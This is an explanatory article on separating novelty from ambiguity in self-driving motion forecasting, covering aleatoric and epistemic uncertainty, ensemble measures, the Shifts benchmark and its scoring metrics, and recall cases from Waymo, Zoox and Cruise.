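# Uncertainty in self-driving motion forecasting: separating novel situations from complex familiar ones

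## Two sources of error in predicting where other road users will go

Motion forecasting, or trajectory prediction, predicts where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving vehicle's perception system locates these road users, and its planner uses the forecasts to choose the vehicle's path. For example, the vehicle brakes if a car is predicted to pull out of a side road, and otherwise drives on. A wrong forecast can cause a collision, so the planner needs an estimate of how reliable each forecast is.

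*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons why forecasts fail. The scene may be novel, or unlike the data the model learned from. Or the scene may be of a familiar kind but complex, with several plausible outcomes, and the road user takes one that the forecast missed or assigned a low probability. Novelty and complexity correspond only roughly to the older statistical terms epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, respectively.

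### From tracks and maps to several possible futures

A forecasting model uses the recent tracks of nearby road users and a detailed map. Wiederer and colleagues used ten-second recordings from the Shifts dataset, sampled at five frames a second. Their model receives the first five seconds and predicts each road user's 25 positions over the next five. Each frame of a track gives the road user's position, velocity and acceleration, and whether it is a vehicle or a pedestrian. The map divides lanes into short pieces of centreline, each labelled with its speed limit, its priority and whether the traffic light leaves it open.

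Most current models make a forecast in two stages. An encoder turns the scene around a road user into a vector of numbers, called the features, and a decoder turns the features into a forecast. In this model, the encoder covers a radius of 50 metres and produces 128 numbers.

The decoder outputs several distinct possible futures, called modes, each with a probability, because a single predicted path would not be enough. For example, a car might stop at the top of the stem of a T-junction, with no indicator on, as the self-driving vehicle approaches along the crossbar. The car may turn left or right, and averaging the two paths would produce one that runs straight ahead into the kerb. The decoder might instead output a left turn and a right turn at 50% each.

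The usual way to write this down is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, which Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, call the de facto standard in the field:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal N\left(y_t;\,\mu_{k,t},\,\Sigma_{k,t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the scene, $y_t$ is the road user's position at step $t$, and $\pi_k$ is the probability of mode $k$. The bell curve for mode $k$ at step $t$ is centred at $\mu_{k,t}$, and $\Sigma_{k,t}$ sets its spread. Wiederer and colleagues used five modes. A confident forecast puts nearly all its probability on one mode and gives that mode a small spread.

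### How researchers score a forecast

The average displacement error (ADE) of a mode is the mean distance between its predicted positions and the true ones:

$$\mathrm{ADE}_k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\mu_{k,t}\rVert$$

Suppose the waiting car turns left, and the left mode is off by 0.5 metres on average while the right mode is off by 12. The minimum ADE counts only the best mode, so it is 0.5 metres, and it would be the same if the model had given the left turn a probability of 1%. The weighted ADE weights each mode's error by its probability, so with both modes at 50% it is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times12=6.25$ metres.

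The weighted form accounts for the probabilities, but it rewards overconfidence. If 60% of drivers at this junction turn left, an accurate 60/40 forecast scores 6.0 metres on average over many cars, while a forecast that gives the left turn a probability of 100% gets a better (lower) score of 5.1 metres.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids this. It is $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the path that the road user really took, so it is large when the model gave the true outcome a low density. With the modes' shapes held fixed and well apart, its average is lowest when the stated probabilities match the real frequencies. A left turn that had a probability of 1% costs about 3.9 more, in natural-log units, than one that had 50%. (Densities can exceed 1 when the spread is small, so the NLL of a good forecast can be negative.)

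NLL is also a natural training objective, and Wiederer and colleagues trained with it. Many developers do not, because models trained directly on the mixture tend to collapse all their modes onto nearly the same path. The common alternative is winner-take-all training, in which each example adjusts only the mode closest to the true path. This keeps the modes apart, but Wu and colleagues describe how the network splits one manoeuvre, such as driving straight on, into many near-copies and can assign a low probability to a common and correct future. If such a model gives a planner a 50/50 split, that split may be an artefact of the training method.

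### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty that more training data cannot remove, given the available inputs. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a car that is equally likely to turn left or right at a T-junction. If nothing in the car's track or the map hints at the turn, 50/50 is the best possible forecast, however many examples the model has trained on. The driver knows which way the car will go, but the model's inputs don't include that information. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines aleatoric uncertainty in driving by the fact that whatever affects the driver's next decision is only partly observable. In the traffic recordings the study analysed, high aleatoric uncertainty came mainly from differences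 in driving behaviour and from unknown intended directions.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at 50/50, but could look up only the second answer in a dictionary. A forecasting model has the same kind of uncertainty at a T-junction whose left arm is a busway if its training data included no busways. It may predict that a car is equally likely to turn left or right, and an afternoon of recording at that junction would correct the error.

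So the same 50/50 forecast can mean two things, and the forecast alone does not show which. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that most forecasting models predict one distribution over outcomes, which covers only aleatoric uncertainty. The standard way to detect epistemic uncertainty is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of it.

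The arithmetic uses entropy, which for a left turn with probability $p$ is $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 1 bit at 50/50 and 0 when one outcome is certain. For two ensemble members with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and average $\bar p$,

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\tfrac12\left[H(p_1)+H(p_2)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much an observer would learn about the outcome from being told which member is right. In practice one computes it by subtraction. (Real forecasts spread over continuous positions, so their entropies need estimating by sampling.)

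| Member A, left/right | Member B, left/right | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the top three rows, the averaged forecast is 50/50 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, so a planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish the three cases. When both members predict 50/50, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. When one member gives left a 100% probability and the other gives it 0%, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. When one predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90, each member's forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between them.

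In the bottom row, both members give 90/10, so the epistemic term is zero. It would be zero even if real drivers split evenly, because it measures only disagreement between members, and members that learned from the same data can make the same mistake. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that when training drives every member to the same predictor, disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. Ensemble training in practice is closer to a second case, in which the networks fit one fixed dataset exactly. For a simplified model of this case, Young shows that the disagreement is left over from the random starting weights and that a training setting controls its scale.

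### Why a measure of reliability should cover both

Two scores are useful to a planner. A novelty score should be high when a scene is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it differs from the training data; scenes similar to the training data are in-distribution. An error score should be high when the forecast will be inaccurate, whatever the cause. Each score can be high or low, which gives four cases. Wiederer and colleagues do not specify how a planner should use such scores, so the responses below are only sensible guesses.

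| | Low predicted error | High predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | The car at the T-junction has already begun to turn left. Plan on the forecast. | The car waits at the T-junction with no indicator on. Slow down, leave room for either turn, and let the car commit. |
| **Novel scene** | A tow truck drags a pickup backwards and at an angle, and the model gives one confident path for it. Disregard the low error score, keep well clear, and save the recording for training. | Snow hides the lanes at a junction in an unfamiliar city, and the forecast scatters. Slow down, and call for human help if it goes on. |

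A system with only an error score would treat the towed pickup like the car that is already turning. This is the dangerous case. Wiederer and colleagues warn that a scene with low uncertainty and a high novelty score needs care because the training data offers no support for the forecast. The error score is no safeguard here, since a network that learned to predict the forecaster's errors from familiar scenes may fail on the same novel ones. A system with only a novelty score fails in familiar scenes, where it would approach the waiting car the same way as the turning one.

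Combining the two into a single alarm would also be a mistake, because the remedies differ. Waiting a second usually shows whether the car will go left or right, while extra recordings won't help. For the towed pickup, the forecast may be no better a second later, but the recording can improve the next version of the model. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest a human takeover when epistemic uncertainty is high, but that would make no sense every time a driver forgets to indicate at a junction. Caution also has drawbacks. Wu and colleagues warn that a planner that plans for many unlikely futures may brake abruptly in ordinary traffic.

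The towed pickup example comes from a real collision in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle, across a turn lane and a traffic lane. *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collision to Waymo's software wrongly predicting the pickup's motion because the pickup and tow truck pointed in different directions. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo reported the fault, which affected up to 444 vehicles, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The company did not publish how much probability the forecast put on the wrong path,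 so the case may belong in either cell of the bottom row. Still, the same misprediction twice within minutes points to something the software had not learned, because a driver's whim would vary from one encounter to the next.

A crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, illustrates the familiar row. An empty robotaxi from Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, met a car that was approaching slowly from the side. The robotaxi slowed and steered right, expecting the car to continue, but the car stopped and the two collided, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. In its recall filing with NHTSA, Zoox described the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would enter the robotaxi's lane. The recall covered 270 vehicles, according to NHTSA. The situation resembles the T-junction because a car noses out and then either goes or stops, and both are everyday behaviour.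 A novelty score would therefore probably have stayed low. The planner lacked a forecast that included the possibility of the car stopping, or an error score that flagged the omission.

### Where novelty and epistemic uncertainty part company

The rows of that table overlap with epistemic uncertainty and the columns with aleatoric, but there are exceptions on both sides. Much of the field assumes a similar correspondence. *probly* (2026), a paper that compares many uncertainty methods, notes that when researchers evaluate uncertainty with OOD detection, they most often treat the result as a proxy for the quality of the epistemic estimate.

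Some familiar scenes carry epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one driver in 5,000 makes a U-turn at the T-junction. The junction, the city and the weather all match the training data, so any benchmark would label the scene in-distribution. But the training data contains very few U-turns, so the model's estimate of their frequency may be far off, and more recordings would improve it. A collision in San Francisco on March 23, 2023 was similar in some respects. A car from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving unit, ran into the back of an articulated city bus. The bus's rear section had hidden the front one from view, and the software kept predicting that the front was pulling the rear forward, while the bus was braking. Cruise called the circumstances rare in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). Buses pulling out of stops are common there, but the combination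 of the hidden section and the braking was unusual.

Conversely, a novel scene may be easy to predict. A car that follows its lane down an empty street is predictable even in a city the model has never seen. A forecaster outputs positions, which it can express as easily in a new city as in the old one. The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) takes the stricter view that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. This is true of a classifier faced with a new class, since a network that knows only cats and dogs has no correct label for an airplane. On Shifts, the weighted ADE of Wiederer and colleagues' model was 1.03 metres on familiar scenes and 1.23 metres on scenes from new cities or bad weather, about 20% more. This modest gap shows that forecasting is still feasible in new places, although an average can hide a few very bad forecasts.

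*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also argues on principle that epistemic uncertainty about the outcome cannot be the same as uncertainty about whether the input is novel. If a model were trained on unlimited familiar data, its parameters would settle and its measured epistemic uncertainty would fall to zero, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In a small test with an image classifier, the epistemic estimate became less useful for spotting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. When familiar images contained several objects, and so had several defensible labels, uncertainty scores ranked an unfamiliar image above them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A car at a T-junction that isn't signalling is similarly familiar but ambiguous, because it could turn either way.

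Those experiments used classifiers, and the evidence from traffic is more favorable to the epistemic measure. Distelzweig and colleagues altered recorded scenes by deleting lanes or scrambling a car's past positions, and their ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose clearly in most of the altered versions. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty also rose, which it should not do if it reflected only the drivers' freedom of choice. Epistemic estimates therefore seem to be a useful but imperfect signal of novelty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports a compatible result for images. Mutual information was best at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but deciding which predictions to trust required a measure matched to the error one cares about.

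Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. In a junction version of Young's central example, every recording comes from ordinary T-junctions where drivers turn left and right equally often. At one new junction the crossbar is a one-way street, the map does not show its direction, and either direction is equally likely. The uncertainty about which way the next car there will turn is 1 bit, and all of it is epistemic, because someone who knew the street's direction would have no uncertainty. Observing one car at the new junction would remove it, whereas ten million more recordings from the ordinary junctions would leave it at 1 bit. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The difference between rare scenes inside the training distribution and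 novel scenes outside it is one of degree. If one in a million recordings came from the new junction, it would take roughly a million recordings to reduce the uncertainty much. Sending the fleet around the same streets again may therefore reduce uncertainty very little for the money spent.

### Where complexity and aleatoric uncertainty part company

An error score is high whenever the forecast is likely to be wrong, and a driver's free choice is only one cause. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate three gaps between a prediction and the truth. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the outcome itself. The second is that the best model of the chosen type may fall short of the best possible predictor, and the third is that the trained model may fall short of the best of its type because it had too little data. They count both of these shortfalls as epistemic. Wiederer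 and colleagues show two familiar scenes in which their model predicted several futures but missed the real one, a lane change in one scene and a right turn in the other. The error score was rightly high in both, but one cannot tell from the score whether the manoeuvres were unforeseeable or whether a better network would have predicted them. Winner-take-all training also produces uninformative probabilities, another avoidable error that can look like complexity.

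Not everyone classifies error caused by the limits of a model type as epistemic. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that one school counts it as aleatoric, because no amount of data removes it while the model type stays fixed. Another school calls it reducible, because the developers could choose a different type. Complexity is distinct from aleatoric uncertainty under the second definition but nearly the same under the first, where "irreducible" means only "irreducible with this network".

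A model's inputs matter as much as its network. Wiederer and colleagues' model receives positions, velocities, accelerations and the map, but not indicator lights, so it can't use the fact that a car at the T-junction has been signalling left for five seconds. If the indicator were added as an input, and every driver used it and it was right 90% of the time, the aleatoric uncertainty would drop from 1 bit to 0.47, even though the drivers would behave no differently. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the context, and that changing the inputs can turn one into the other.

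The new input may also raise epistemic uncertainty until the network has seen enough examples to learn what a flashing light means, including when a driver has left it on after the last turn. *JUCAL* (2026) states more generally that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty. Some researchers would drop the two-way split; *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that it contains contradictions and offers a replacement. The split remains workable for motion forecasting as long as anyone who reports an aleatoric figure also states the assumed inputs and network.

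## The Shifts benchmark: data, distribution shift and scoring

To check whether a novelty score or an error score works, a researcher needs recordings in which it is known which scenes were unfamiliar and where every road user went. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, published such recordings from the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company, together with a standard way to divide and score them. (The same release covers weather prediction and machine translation.)

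### 600,000 scenes from six places

The motion dataset contains 600,000 scenes of ten seconds each, or 1,667 hours, which made it the largest public dataset of its kind in 2021. Yandex's cars recorded the scenes in Moscow, in Skolkovo and Innopolis (two Russian technology hubs), in Tel Aviv and Modiin in Israel, and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. About 85% of the scenes are from Moscow. Every scene is tagged with its location, season, time of day and precipitation (none, rain, sleet or snow).

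The data consists of tracks and maps, not camera images. The cars' perception software combined lidar, radar and camera readings into a track for each road user, sampled five times a second. A vehicle's track gives its position, velocity, acceleration and orientation, although the orientation may be off by half a turn, swapping the vehicle's front and back. A pedestrian's track gives only position and velocity. Besides the lane details, the map marks road edges and crosswalks.

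A model must forecast the second half of a scene for every vehicle in view at the halfway mark. Malinin and colleagues call each such vehicle a prediction request. They score only the vehicles for which the software recorded all 25 later positions. The training scenes contain about 5.6 million such requests, or 14.5 per scene. Requiring complete recordings makes it simple to compare forecasts with what happened, but it leaves out cars that disappear behind a truck, even though a planner still has to avoid them.

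### The split by city and precipitation

Malinin and colleagues defined a "canonical" split so that different research groups could compare results. They use "shifted" for scenes that are out-of-distribution (OOD).

| Set | In-distribution scenes: Moscow, no precipitation | Shifted scenes: other cities, with or without precipitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 388,406 | none |
| Development | 27,036 | 9,569 (Skolkovo, Modiin, Innopolis) |
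| Evaluation | 26,865 | 9,939 (Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor) |

Researchers tune their methods on the development set and report final scores on the evaluation set. The shifted data in the two sets comes from different cities, so a method tuned to pick out Innopolis gets no direct advantage in Ann Arbor. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction*, the task page for a 2021 competition on this data, lists the cities differently, with Innopolis in the evaluation set and Tel Aviv in the development set. The scene counts support the version in the table, since the evaluation data contains 6,617 scenes from Ann Arbor and 3,322 from Tel Aviv, which add up to 9,939.

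The split ignores season and time of day, so a night scene in Moscow is in-distribution. It also leaves out the Moscow scenes with rain, sleet or snow. Malinin and colleagues intend the location and weather tags for analysing results, not for building models, because a car on the road will meet conditions that differ from the training data in ways that are not known in advance.

### Why uncertainty should track error

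Before Shifts, researchers usually tested robustness and uncertainty estimates separately. They measured robustness by how much accuracy fell on shifted data, and judged uncertainty estimates by how well they separated shifted data from familiar data. Malinin and colleagues treat the two as parts of one problem. In their view, errors become more likely and larger as the shift increases, so a good uncertainty estimate should rise with the shift and thereby indicate how large the error will be.

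Their reason is that forecasts can be good on shifted scenes and bad on in-distribution ones. A model may be accurate on a shifted scene, such as a car following its lane through Ann Arbor, and its uncertainty should then be low. It may also be poor on a rare in-distribution scene, such as a car reversing down a dry Moscow street. In the training data, the tag for moving backwards occurs about once for every 92 tags for moving forwards. A test that measured only how well uncertainty separates shifted scenes from in-distribution ones would penalise a model for giving low uncertainty to the first car and high uncertainty to the second, although both responses are sensible.

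The argument is convincing for an error score but weaker as a case against measuring novelty separately, because it relies on judging the uncertainty estimate after the outcome is known. A planner must decide beforehand whether to trust a low uncertainty estimate for something like the towed pickup. Malinin and colleagues include a separation test among their metrics, but the competition did not use it for ranking.

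### Two outputs for every vehicle

For each prediction request, a model returns one or more trajectories with confidences that sum to one, much like modes and their probabilities. It also returns a single uncertainty score for the whole request. For the car waiting at the T-junction, it might return a left turn and a right turn with confidences of 0.5 each, and an uncertainty score of 7.

The confidences alone would not be enough, because they only compare the trajectories with each other. They must add up to 100% even when the scene is unlike anything in the model's training data. The uncertainty score should indicate when none of the trajectories can be trusted much. Malinin and colleagues expect it to be high both in unfamiliar settings and when a vehicle's path is inherently ambiguous, so it has to serve as both a novelty score and an error score.

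The 7 has no unit. Every metric that uses the score depends only on how it ranks the requests, so doubling all the scores would not change the results. A model can therefore do well on Shifts even if a planner cannot tell which score corresponds to an expected error of, say, two metres.

### Replacing uncertain forecasts with the truth

The main test of the uncertainty score is the error-retention curve. The researcher replaces the forecasts with the true paths one at a time, starting with the most uncertain. Each replacement reduces that forecast's error to zero, and plotting the mean error over all forecasts after each step gives a curve that falls to zero. If the uncertainty scores are good, the largest errors disappear first and the curve falls quickly.

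Suppose a model makes three forecasts, with errors of 6, 2 and 1 metres:

| Forecasts replaced | Mean error, worst forecast first (m) | Mean error, best forecast first (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

R-AUC is the area under this curve, where the horizontal axis is the fraction of forecasts replaced, from 0 to 1. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.94 for the ideal order and 2.06 for the worst. A random order gives 1.5 on average.

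R-AUC also falls when the forecasts themselves improve. Malinin and colleagues intended this because they want one number that covers both accuracy and uncertainty, but it makes comparisons between models hard to interpret. If a second model halves all three errors and assigns its uncertainty scores at random, its R-AUC averages 0.75, which is better than the 0.94 that the first model gets with a perfect order. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that the metric can be more sensitive to accuracy than to the quality of the uncertainty scores, so they plot the curves for random and perfect orders next to the real one. Where the real curve falls between them shows how informative the scores are.

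They describe the replacement as a person helping the machine when it is unsure. That is realistic for translation, where a human can supply the right sentence, but nobody can supply a car's true path until the car has driven it. The planner can only slow down or leave more room, which limits the harm from a bad forecast without correcting it. Malinin and colleagues take 5% as the largest share of inputs that a system should reject. At an average of 14.5 prediction requests per scene, that is about 0.7 rejected vehicles per scene, too many for a remote operator to handle, although a planner could give each one a little extra space.

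### Acceptable forecasts, and telling cities apart

F1-retention reduces the influence of error size. The researcher first sets a threshold below which an error counts as acceptable. The uncertainty scores then have to identify the acceptable forecasts: the model keeps the forecasts with the lowest uncertainty and rejects the rest. Precision $P$ is the share of kept forecasts that are acceptable, recall $R$ is the share of acceptable forecasts that are kept, and

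$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If three forecasts have errors of 6, 2 and 1 metres and the threshold is 2.5 metres, two are acceptable. Keeping all three gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. Rejecting the 6-metre forecast raises F1 to 1, and rejecting the 2-metre forecast as well lowers it to 0.67, because that forecast was acceptable. Rejecting the 1-metre forecast first and then the 2-metre one lowers F1 from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0. F1-AUC is the area under the curve of F1 against the fraction of forecasts kept, and higher is better. Malinin and colleagues also report F1 with 95% of forecasts kept, to match their limit on rejections.

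AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen request from a shifted scene has a higher uncertainty score than one from an in-distribution scene, so 50% is chance level and 100% is perfect separation. It measures how well the score detects novelty, as defined by the split, without taking prediction errors into account, while R-AUC and F1-AUC count errors from both novelty and complexity.

A rough calculation shows that these abilities are almost unrelated on Shifts, so a method can be excellent at one task and score little better than chance on the metric for the other. The forecaster of Wiederer and colleagues had about 20% more error on shifted scenes than on in-distribution ones, and shifted scenes make up 27% of the evaluation set. If its uncertainty scores ranked every shifted scene above every in-distribution one but were otherwise random, AUROC would be 100%. Replacing all the shifted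 forecasts would still remove only about 31% of the total error, and R-AUC would be only about 4% better than with random scores. Conversely, if the scores ranked every forecast exactly by its error, AUROC would be about 54%, assuming the errors in both groups followed exponential distributions. That assumption is a guess, but a reasonable one for a quantity with many small values and a few large ones.

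The weather part of Shifts provides direct evidence of the same conflict. Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of ten models to predict temperature and compared several of its uncertainty scores. A score for total uncertainty was better at finding unacceptable predictions, with an F1-AUC of 52.4% against 50.4% for a score based only on disagreement between the models. The disagreement score was much better at detecting shifted data, with an AUROC of 79.9% against 66.0%.

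### Why weighted ADE favours driving straight on at a T-junction

Yandex Research first used weighted ADE to measure error in the retention curves. During the competition it switched to a corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL) because weighted ADE handles multiple possible futures badly.

The trouble with weighted ADE is that it sums each trajectory's confidence times its expected distance from the truth, regardless of where the other trajectories are. A model minimises this sum by placing every trajectory at the single point with the smallest expected distance, which is a kind of median of the possible futures. If half the drivers at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, that point lies between the two, straight ahead, where no driver goes.

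Malinin and colleagues illustrate this with a single number in place of a path. The true position is near +10 half the time and near −10 the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 around each. One forecast puts a mode at each of the two positions, with confidences of 0.5, and another puts both modes at 0. Recomputing the expected scores gives somewhat different figures from the printed ones:

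| Forecast | Weighted ADE, printed | Weighted ADE, recomputed | cNLL, printed | cNLL, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes at +10 and −10 | 201.5 | 10.4 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Both modes at 0 | 101.5 | 10.0 | 50.75 | 50.5 |

The printed values for weighted ADE, 201 and 101, are close to the mean squared distances, although ADE uses plain distance. With plain distance, the correct forecast has one mode that is off by 0.8 on average and another that is off by 20, which gives 10.4 when the two are weighted equally. The wrong forecast, at 0, is always off by about 10. It still scores better, so the argument holds, but its error is only about 4% lower instead of half as large.

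Weighted ADE gives the kerb this small advantage only where drivers split equally between the turns. If 51% of drivers went to −10, the best single position would already be about −7.9, most of the way to the more common turn. Where the split is uneven, as at the 60/40 junction, weighted ADE rewards overconfidence, and this probably affects more scenes.

The cNLL avoids both by adding up the modes inside a logarithm:

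$$\mathrm{cNLL}=-\ln\sum_{d}c^{(d)}\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{25}\lVert y_t-s_t^{(d)}\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the true position in metres at step $t$, and $s_t^{(d)}$ is the position in trajectory $d$, which has confidence $c^{(d)}$. A forecast needs only one trajectory close to the truth to score well. The other trajectory only adds a penalty for the confidence assigned to it, which is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, when the split is even. In the example, the scatter of 1 around each position adds 0.5, for a total of 1.19. The forecast at 0 has no mode near the truth and scores 50.5. The score is called "corrected" because Malinin and colleagues subtract a constant so that a perfect forecast scores exactly 0, as a replaced forecast must on a retention curve.

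The cNLL has its own bias, because the formula fixes every mode's spread at one metre. A trajectory that is off by one metre at every step adds 12.5 to the score, and one that is off by two metres adds 50. Giving the correct turn a confidence of 1% instead of 50% adds only 3.9, about as much as being off by 0.56 metres throughout. The score therefore depends mainly on whether any trajectory came close, and much less on the confidences. A model also cannot improve its score by predicting a wider spread for a hesitant driver, as it could with the ordinary negative log-likelihood.

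Squaring the distances also changes the retention curve. If the errors of 6, 2 and 1 metres apply at every step, they become 450, 50 and 12.5. Replacing the worst forecast then removes 88% of the total, compared with 67% for plain distances. R-AUC on cNLL, which decided the competition's ranking, therefore depends heavily on whether a small number of very bad forecasts receive high uncertainty scores. That emphasis seems sensible for safety, even if safety wasn't the reason for choosing it.

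### How well city and weather labels capture novelty

Results on Shifts mostly reflect the effect of new cities rather than new weather. The evaluation data contains 5,726 scenes with precipitation, but the split leaves out 3,669 of them because they come from Moscow. At most 2,057 of the 9,939 shifted scenes therefore had rain, sleet or snow, so at least 79% were dry. Since every shifted scene is also in a new city, the standard scores cannot isolate the effect of precipitation. Malinin and colleagues supply tools for dividing the data differently, and the unused Moscow scenes would make a good test of weather in a familiar city.

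Precipitation may not change a forecaster's inputs much. It affects the tracks only if it changes how people drive or makes the sensors work less well, and slow traffic on a wet street looks much like congestion on a dry one. The tag also doesn't describe the road surface. More than half of the training scenes date from winter, so a Moscow street covered in old snow on a clear day probably counts as in-distribution.

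Yandex may have weakened the shift further when it cleaned the data. It removed scenes where an onboard system failed or the tracks broke physical laws, for instance with impossible accelerations or colliding vehicles. This was reasonable because faulty tracks make poor ground truth, but heavy snow can cause such faults, so the filter may have removed the scenes where weather affected the inputs most. Filtering out colliding tracks would presumably discard real collisions too.

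A new city can also look familiar. The tags for stationary vehicles in the training data are nearly as numerous as those for vehicles moving forwards, and a parked car in Ann Arbor gives a forecaster little that a parked car in Moscow would not. If only a fraction $q$ of the shifted requests look any different from the training data, even a perfect novelty score can only guess on the rest, which limits AUROC to

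$$q+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{1+q}{2}$$

If $q$ were 40%, the ceiling would be 70%. The real value of $q$ for Shifts is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a low AUROC reflects a poor method or labels that cannot be inferred from the inputs. Malinin and colleagues' baselines reached at most 52.8% on the evaluation set. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reached 71.0% with a score computed from gradients, so the ceiling cannot be much below 71%.

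A high AUROC would not be conclusive either. A detector might score well by recognizing Ann Arbor from a speed limit that Moscow does not use, a detail with no bearing on how the cars there will move. It could also lose points for flagging the reversing car in Moscow, even though it should flag that car.

Yandex selected the scenes from a much larger collection, favouring those in which its own motion forecaster had made mistakes and locations where its cars drove less often. This gives researchers more of the interesting cases, but it also fills the in-distribution set with difficult scenes. Average errors on Shifts are therefore probably higher than in ordinary driving, and an uncertainty score that responds to complexity will be high in Moscow too. Malinin and colleagues similarly suggest that their baselines' AUROC may be weak because all the scenes, shifted or not, contain a lot of aleatoric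 uncertainty.

### Availability and newer tests of distribution shift

The competition ended in November 2021. According to the timeline in Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, the organisers released the true paths and tags for the evaluation set on November 30 that year, and the challenge has since become an independent international project. Yandex's licence permits non-commercial use and modified versions. The dataset was still in use in 2026, when De Vita and colleagues trained and tested on the canonical split.

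They also used Argoverse, another public collection of driving tracks, to build a different kind of shift. They removed all left turns from the training data, trained a forecaster on the rest, and checked whether a novelty score would flag the left turns at test time. They did the same with right turns and with fast driving. These labels describe how the vehicle moves, so they relate much more closely to the model's input than a city's name does. The gap is artificial, however, because no company would train a forecaster on data without left turns.

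The most systematic recent attempt is *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026). The researchers note that such driving datasets don't generally include weather and time of day. They divided about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public motion dataset in three ways, each time holding back about 15% for testing. The first test set has the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, which the researchers then delete to see whether the forecasts get worse. The second has the scenes that score highest for safety relevance, and the third has unusual road layouts. With a random split, test errors were on average within about 1% of those on familiar data. With the three deliberate splits, the mean minimum ADE rose by 24%, 14% and 13% respectively.

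The result for road layouts helps to separate novelty from complexity. The layouts held back are mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, which should be easier to predict than the busy junctions in the training data. Yet the minimum ADE of the four main models rose by between 10% and 26%. The unfamiliar maps seem to have caused most of this increase, because the results of a simple model that received neither the map nor the other road users differed by only 0.4% between the two sets. Higher speeds, which leave more room for error because a fast car covers more ground, would probably have affected that model too. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

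ControlledShifts measures accuracy and does not require an uncertainty score, so it does not replace Shifts. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) distinguishes OOD detection, which identifies unfamiliar inputs, from OOD generalisation, which aims to keep predictions accurate on them. Most of the newer tests concern generalisation. In *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing forecasters, models trained on the Argoverse 2 dataset and tested on roundabout recordings did much worse than models trained on roundabouts. Further training on a small sample of roundabout data largely closed the gap, as one would expect if the added error was epistemic. *Shift & Drift* (2026) similarly takes planners trained on North American and Singaporean data and tests them on 1,182 scenarios from four German cities and San Francisco.

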